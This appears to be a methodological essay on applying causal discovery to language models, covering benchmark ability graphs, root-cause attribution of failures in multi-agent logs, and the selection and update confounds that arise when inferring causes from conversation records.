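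HCA would have drawn three arrows from any data, because it allows every ability to affect all later ones and estimates only the order and the weights. The direct arrow from general ability to mathematics has a weight between −0.22 and 0.06, so there may be no direct effect. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that two abilities could be correlated without either causing the other, a case their method can't represent.

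### Fine-tuning as an experiment

Unlike most similar studies, this study included an intervention. The researchers fine-tuned base models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4, and measured whether the models also improved at mathematics. The last column of the table shows the rise in IFEval score multiplied by IFEval's weight in the instruction-following factor (0.93) and by the weight of the arrow from that factor to mathematics.

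| Base model | IFEval score | MATH score | Rise in MATH that the graph implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | 10 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | Not one of the four |

Jin and colleagues count this as support for the arrow and point out that the effect is larger for Qwen than for Llama, as the weights suggest. But Qwen improved only a third to a half as much as the graph implies, and Llama-3-8B didn't improve at all. The models were also trained on IFEval's own prompts, so they may have learned that benchmark rather than instruction following in general. Instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard improved more (from 29% to 55% on MATH for Qwen2.5-14B), but their developers may have trained them on mathematics as well.

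The arrow could come partly from how the factors are defined. The instruction-following factor includes the MATH score with a weight of 0.77, and the mathematics factor is almost exactly the MATH score. If IFEval and MATH were unrelated and varied equally, regressing MATH on 0.93 × IFEval + 0.77 × MATH would still give a slope of 0.53. The estimated weights for Qwen, 0.54 and 0.59, are only slightly larger than this slope, but HCA is not a plain regression, so the comparison doesn't prove that the arrow is an artefact.

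The graph also changes with the choice of models. When Jin and colleagues removed models that scored worse than their base model, the weight from general ability to instruction following in Qwen2.5-14B fell from 1.70 to −0.18, and the arrow from instruction following to mathematics no longer had the same sign for all four base models. When they instead added two more base models, that arrow stayed positive, but the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and specialised skills. They also ran HCA on three sets of mathematics questions, and it put college mathematics ahead of elementary and high-school mathematics, which they call counterintuitive.

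### Differences between models and mechanisms inside one

Even when models share the same base model, whoever fine-tuned each one remains an important common cause of its scores. A team with more money or skill may add both good instruction data and good mathematics data, so its model's instruction-following and mathematics scores rise together even if neither ability helps the other. In estimating the average effect of fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues raise the related problem that developers may pick Qwen for mathematical projects because it responds well to that kind of training.

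Even a correct graph over these scores would describe what happens to one score when training changes another, not what happens in a forward pass. A model could use entirely separate heads and MLPs to follow instructions and to solve equations, although training that improves one ability usually improves the other. To find out whether the two abilities share components, a researcher would have to ablate the components that matter for IFEval and measure the effect on MATH.

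### Finding the step that made agents fail

In a multi-agent system, several language models divide up a task, call tools and send each other messages. If the task fails, developers want to know which step was responsible. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed, and *ReCast* (2026) uses a similar definition. Both definitions describe the result of an experiment, but the benchmarks mostly rely on people to read the log and judge which step was responsible.

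*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) points out that causal discovery methods such as PC and NOTEARS learn from repeated measurements of the same variables, whereas an agent's log is a sequence of actions that differs from run to run. Researchers therefore have to describe every step with the same set of features.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with an algorithm called CDC-MAS. (The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes work of this kind as using causal discovery to find critical steps.) The algorithm has four stages:

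1. Describe each step by its technical difficulty, its interactions with other agents, its timing and the consistency of its text. Summarise the task and the settings of the run in a context vector.
2. Test for conditional independence given the context vector, and keep the edges that remain.
3. Orient the edges, again using the context vector.
4. Rank the steps by the estimated strength of all the paths from each step to the failure.

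The final ranking also uses a simulation of how much the outcome would have improved if each step had gone well. The proof that the method finds the right graph with unlimited data assumes that the context vector captures every common cause. But Ma and colleagues list some that nobody records, such as fluctuations in the performance of outside services.

The method was tested on Who&When, which has 184 human-labelled failures from 127 systems. The systems generated by an algorithm have logs of 5 to 10 steps, while the hand-built ones have logs of up to 130. Three of the baselines used GPT-4o to find the error.

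| Method | Right agent (generated / hand-built) | Right step (generated / hand-built) |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5% / 56.8% | 36.2% / 18.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 54.3% / 55.2% | 12.5% / 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35.2% / 34.5% | 25.5% / 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, binary search | 44.1% / 51.7% | 24.0% / 6.9% |
| Random choice | 29.1% / 12.0% | 19.1% / 4.2% |

The method found the right step more often than any baseline, although it was wrong about four times in five on the hand-built systems. On a second dataset, TRAIL, it found the right step 44.6% of the time for information searches and 14.3% for software tasks, compared with baseline averages of 24.8% and 10.5%. These scores count only exact matches. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score that accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the right one.

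The lead may be less certain than it looks in the table. Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of Who&When for testing, which is about 18 cases, so a single case is worth more than five percentage points. The baselines' scores on hand-built systems, such as 55.17% and 34.48%, don't fit a test set of that size. Those two scores match 32 and 20 out of 58, so the methods may not have been tested on the same cases. Current models may also be better judges than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

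It's also unclear how much the causal graph contributes. Removing the context vector lowered accuracy on the generated systems from 36.2% to 22.3%, but Ma and colleagues didn't try replacing the graph with simple correlations between each step's features and failure. They are also inconsistent about the direction of the graph's arrows. If agent A sends bad data to agent B, A's error causes B's, so the causal arrow should point from A to B, the same direction as the data. Their description of the example matches this, but their formal definition reverses the arrow.

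### Rerunning a corrected step

Ma and colleagues went on to repair 50 failed runs. GPT-4o received the diagnosis and rewrote the step in question, and the agents continued from there. This succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% without a repair. (All 50 runs had originally failed, so the 15.4% presumably comes from running them again unchanged.)

The diagnoses were clearly useful, but the experiment doesn't confirm that they named the right step, because a random change is likely to be worse than a considered repair at any step. Asking GPT-4o to repair a different step with equal care would have separated the effect of the choice of step from the effect of the repair's quality. Repairing a later step can also make a run succeed even if that step wasn't the root cause, and the paper doesn't report how often the successful repairs were at the step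 that people had labelled.

This kind of test can also pick out the wrong step by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with several corrected versions, reruns everything after it, and treats the step as responsible for the failure if at least one version succeeds. If a rerun succeeds by chance 15% of the time, five corrected versions of an irrelevant step will produce at least one success 56% of the time. Rerunning from the original step the same number of times would show how many successes to expect by chance.

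Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, builds this comparison into the method. The agent redraws its action at a given step many times from the same model and then continues, which gives a failure rate with a confidence interval. Take a run of three steps in which only the middle one matters, and suppose it goes wrong 30% of the time. After a failed run:

- redrawing step 1 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, because the agent also redraws step 2;
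- redrawing step 2 lowers it to 30%;
- redrawing step 3 changes nothing.

Step 1 is irrelevant but looks as important as step 2. Shah therefore picks the latest step that still has a clear effect. This rule can conflict with the definition of the root cause as the earliest decisive error. If an agent misreads a file at step 2 and skips the check at step 5 that would have caught it, correcting either step prevents the failure, so the root cause is step 2 under the definition but step 5 under Shah's rule.

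When a failure requires two errors together, Shah uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all the combinations of other steps that could be held fixed. In a synthetic case where two steps shared the responsibility equally, they scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step scored about zero. The tests cover only synthetic cases with known answers, and Shah excludes tools with real side effects, since an agent can't issue the same refund 50 times. Observational methods like that of Ma and colleagues could still be useful for those tools. Methods that rely mainly on a language model's reasoning about the log, such as *DCFA* (2026), also avoid side effects, but they don't infer causes from data across runs.

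### Conversations people chose to keep

No published study appears to have run a causal discovery algorithm on the conversation records of a deployed language model. Such records would violate several of the assumptions these algorithms make.

One problem is selection. A company might have 1,000 conversations in which half the prompts are long and, independently, a fifth of the answers are wrong, but keep only those with a long prompt or a wrong answer.

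| | All conversations | Wrong answers | Conversations kept | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts | 500 | 100 (20%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Short prompts | 500 | 100 (20%) | 100 | 100 (100%) |

In the kept records, prompt length and errors have a correlation of −0.63. PC would keep the edge between them and, since prompts come before answers, direct it from length to errors. But writing longer prompts would not reduce errors. The correlation arises because whether a record is kept depends on both length and errors, which makes it a collider, and looking only at kept records conditions on it.

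FCI can allow for selection as well as hidden common causes, as *CauTion* (2026) notes, but its edge marks are then less specific. A tail at the length variable would mean that length affects either the errors or which records the company keeps. It would be a mistake here to force an arrowhead at the answer, as Sani and colleagues did for predictions, because wrong answers affect which records are kept.

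The company could fix the problem by also keeping a random tenth of the 400 conversations it now throws away. An analyst could then count each of those 40 conversations ten times, giving 100 wrong answers and 400 right ones for short prompts, which restores the true error rate of 20%. Reweighting can't fix the original log, because it contains no short prompts with right answers.

### Answers that shape the next prompt

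In a conversation, the model's answer also affects what the user writes next. Suppose a model refuses 20% of first prompts. Users who get a refusal write a long second prompt 80% of the time, and other users do so 30% of the time. In a table with one row per conversation, long prompts and refusals are correlated. If the analyst allows only arrows from prompts to answers, the algorithm will draw one from long prompts to refusals, which is backwards.

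Giving each turn its own columns solves this, because the first answer comes before the second prompt. It also forces the analyst to specify which effect they mean. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effects of an opening message, a whole conversation, a feature such as incivility, and cumulative exposure to that feature. In its example, an experiment randomly assigns people to a civil or a confrontational chatbot. This gives the effect of the chatbot's instructions, but the amount of incivility a person meets also depends on their replies.

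Logs rarely record the user's intent, so separate columns don't account for it. People who are determined to get a particular answer may word their first prompts in ways that draw refusals, and may write long follow-ups whatever the model says. The log would then show the same 80% and 30%, even though refusals had no effect on the length of follow-ups.

### Models that change without notice

A log may also mix several models under one name. Suppose a company replaces its model halfway through a log without telling anyone. The old version was wrong 10% of the time, and 20% of its prompts were long. The new one is wrong 30% of the time, and 60% of its prompts are long because users have meanwhile started pasting in documents. Within each version, length has no effect on errors. In the combined log, however, 25% of the answers to long prompts are wrong, compared with 17% for short ones. PC would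 therefore draw a false arrow between length and errors.

Adding the model version as a column removes the association. If the version is unknown, an outside researcher can send the same few hundred prompts every day and watch for a sudden change in the answers. The daily prompts have to start before the update, because nobody can query the old version afterwards.

### Updates as natural experiments

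An update with a known date can help to show whether refusals make users write long second prompts or intent explains the whole association. Suppose the update cuts refusals of first prompts from 20% to 10%. The share of long second prompts should then fall from 40% to 35% if refusals have this effect, and stay at 40% if intent is the whole explanation. With 2,000 conversations on each side of the update, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two explanations are easy to tell apart.

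This works only if the update affects second prompts through refusals alone, and most updates also change the tone, length and accuracy of the answers. A change to a single rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, is better evidence. The timing matters too, because news of a release can attract different users, and a company may update its model in response to complaints. New users' first prompts can help check whether the users have changed, since they are written before those users have seen an answer. If these prompts change on the same day as the update, the users have probably changed.

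To find the causes of the model's own answers, we need the opposite situation, where users change and the model stays the same. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016, uses such changes. It divides the data into environments, such as school terms and holidays, and looks for variables that predict the outcome in the same way in all of them. An outcome's direct causes do so as long as the environment doesn't change how the outcome comes about.

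For example, suppose a model gets 40% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones wrong, whatever their length. During the school term, 80% of long questions and 20% of short ones are hard. During the holidays, half of the long questions and half of the short ones are hard.

| | Term | Holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on long prompts | 34% | 25% |
| Wrong on short prompts | 16% | 25% |
| Wrong on hard questions | 40% | 40% |
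| Wrong on easy questions | 10% | 10% |

The error rate changes for a given length but not for a given difficulty, so length alone can't explain the errors, and difficulty is a candidate cause. A model update during the holidays would spoil the comparison by changing the bottom two rows as well. The method also needs environments that differ enough, because every variable looks invariant when nothing changes. Someone also has to label difficulty without looking at the model's answers.

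The closest published study of real conversations, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), uses model updates to study the users. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models, the researchers found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new versions came out, although diversity rose in some cases. They interpret the drops as evidence of a feedback loop, in which models learn people's beliefs from data and then reinforce them. The drops are consistent with this, but they could also come from a change in the model's style or in who was using the service. The study tests one hypothesis chosen in advance and doesn't learn a causal graph.

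A company can avoid most of these problems by giving different versions to randomly chosen users at the same time. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports such an experiment with chatbot personas on a live platform. The groups didn't differ significantly in their earlier use of the service or in what they first came to do. Random assignment should also balance intentions that weren't recorded, so a later difference between the groups' prompts can be attributed to the personas.
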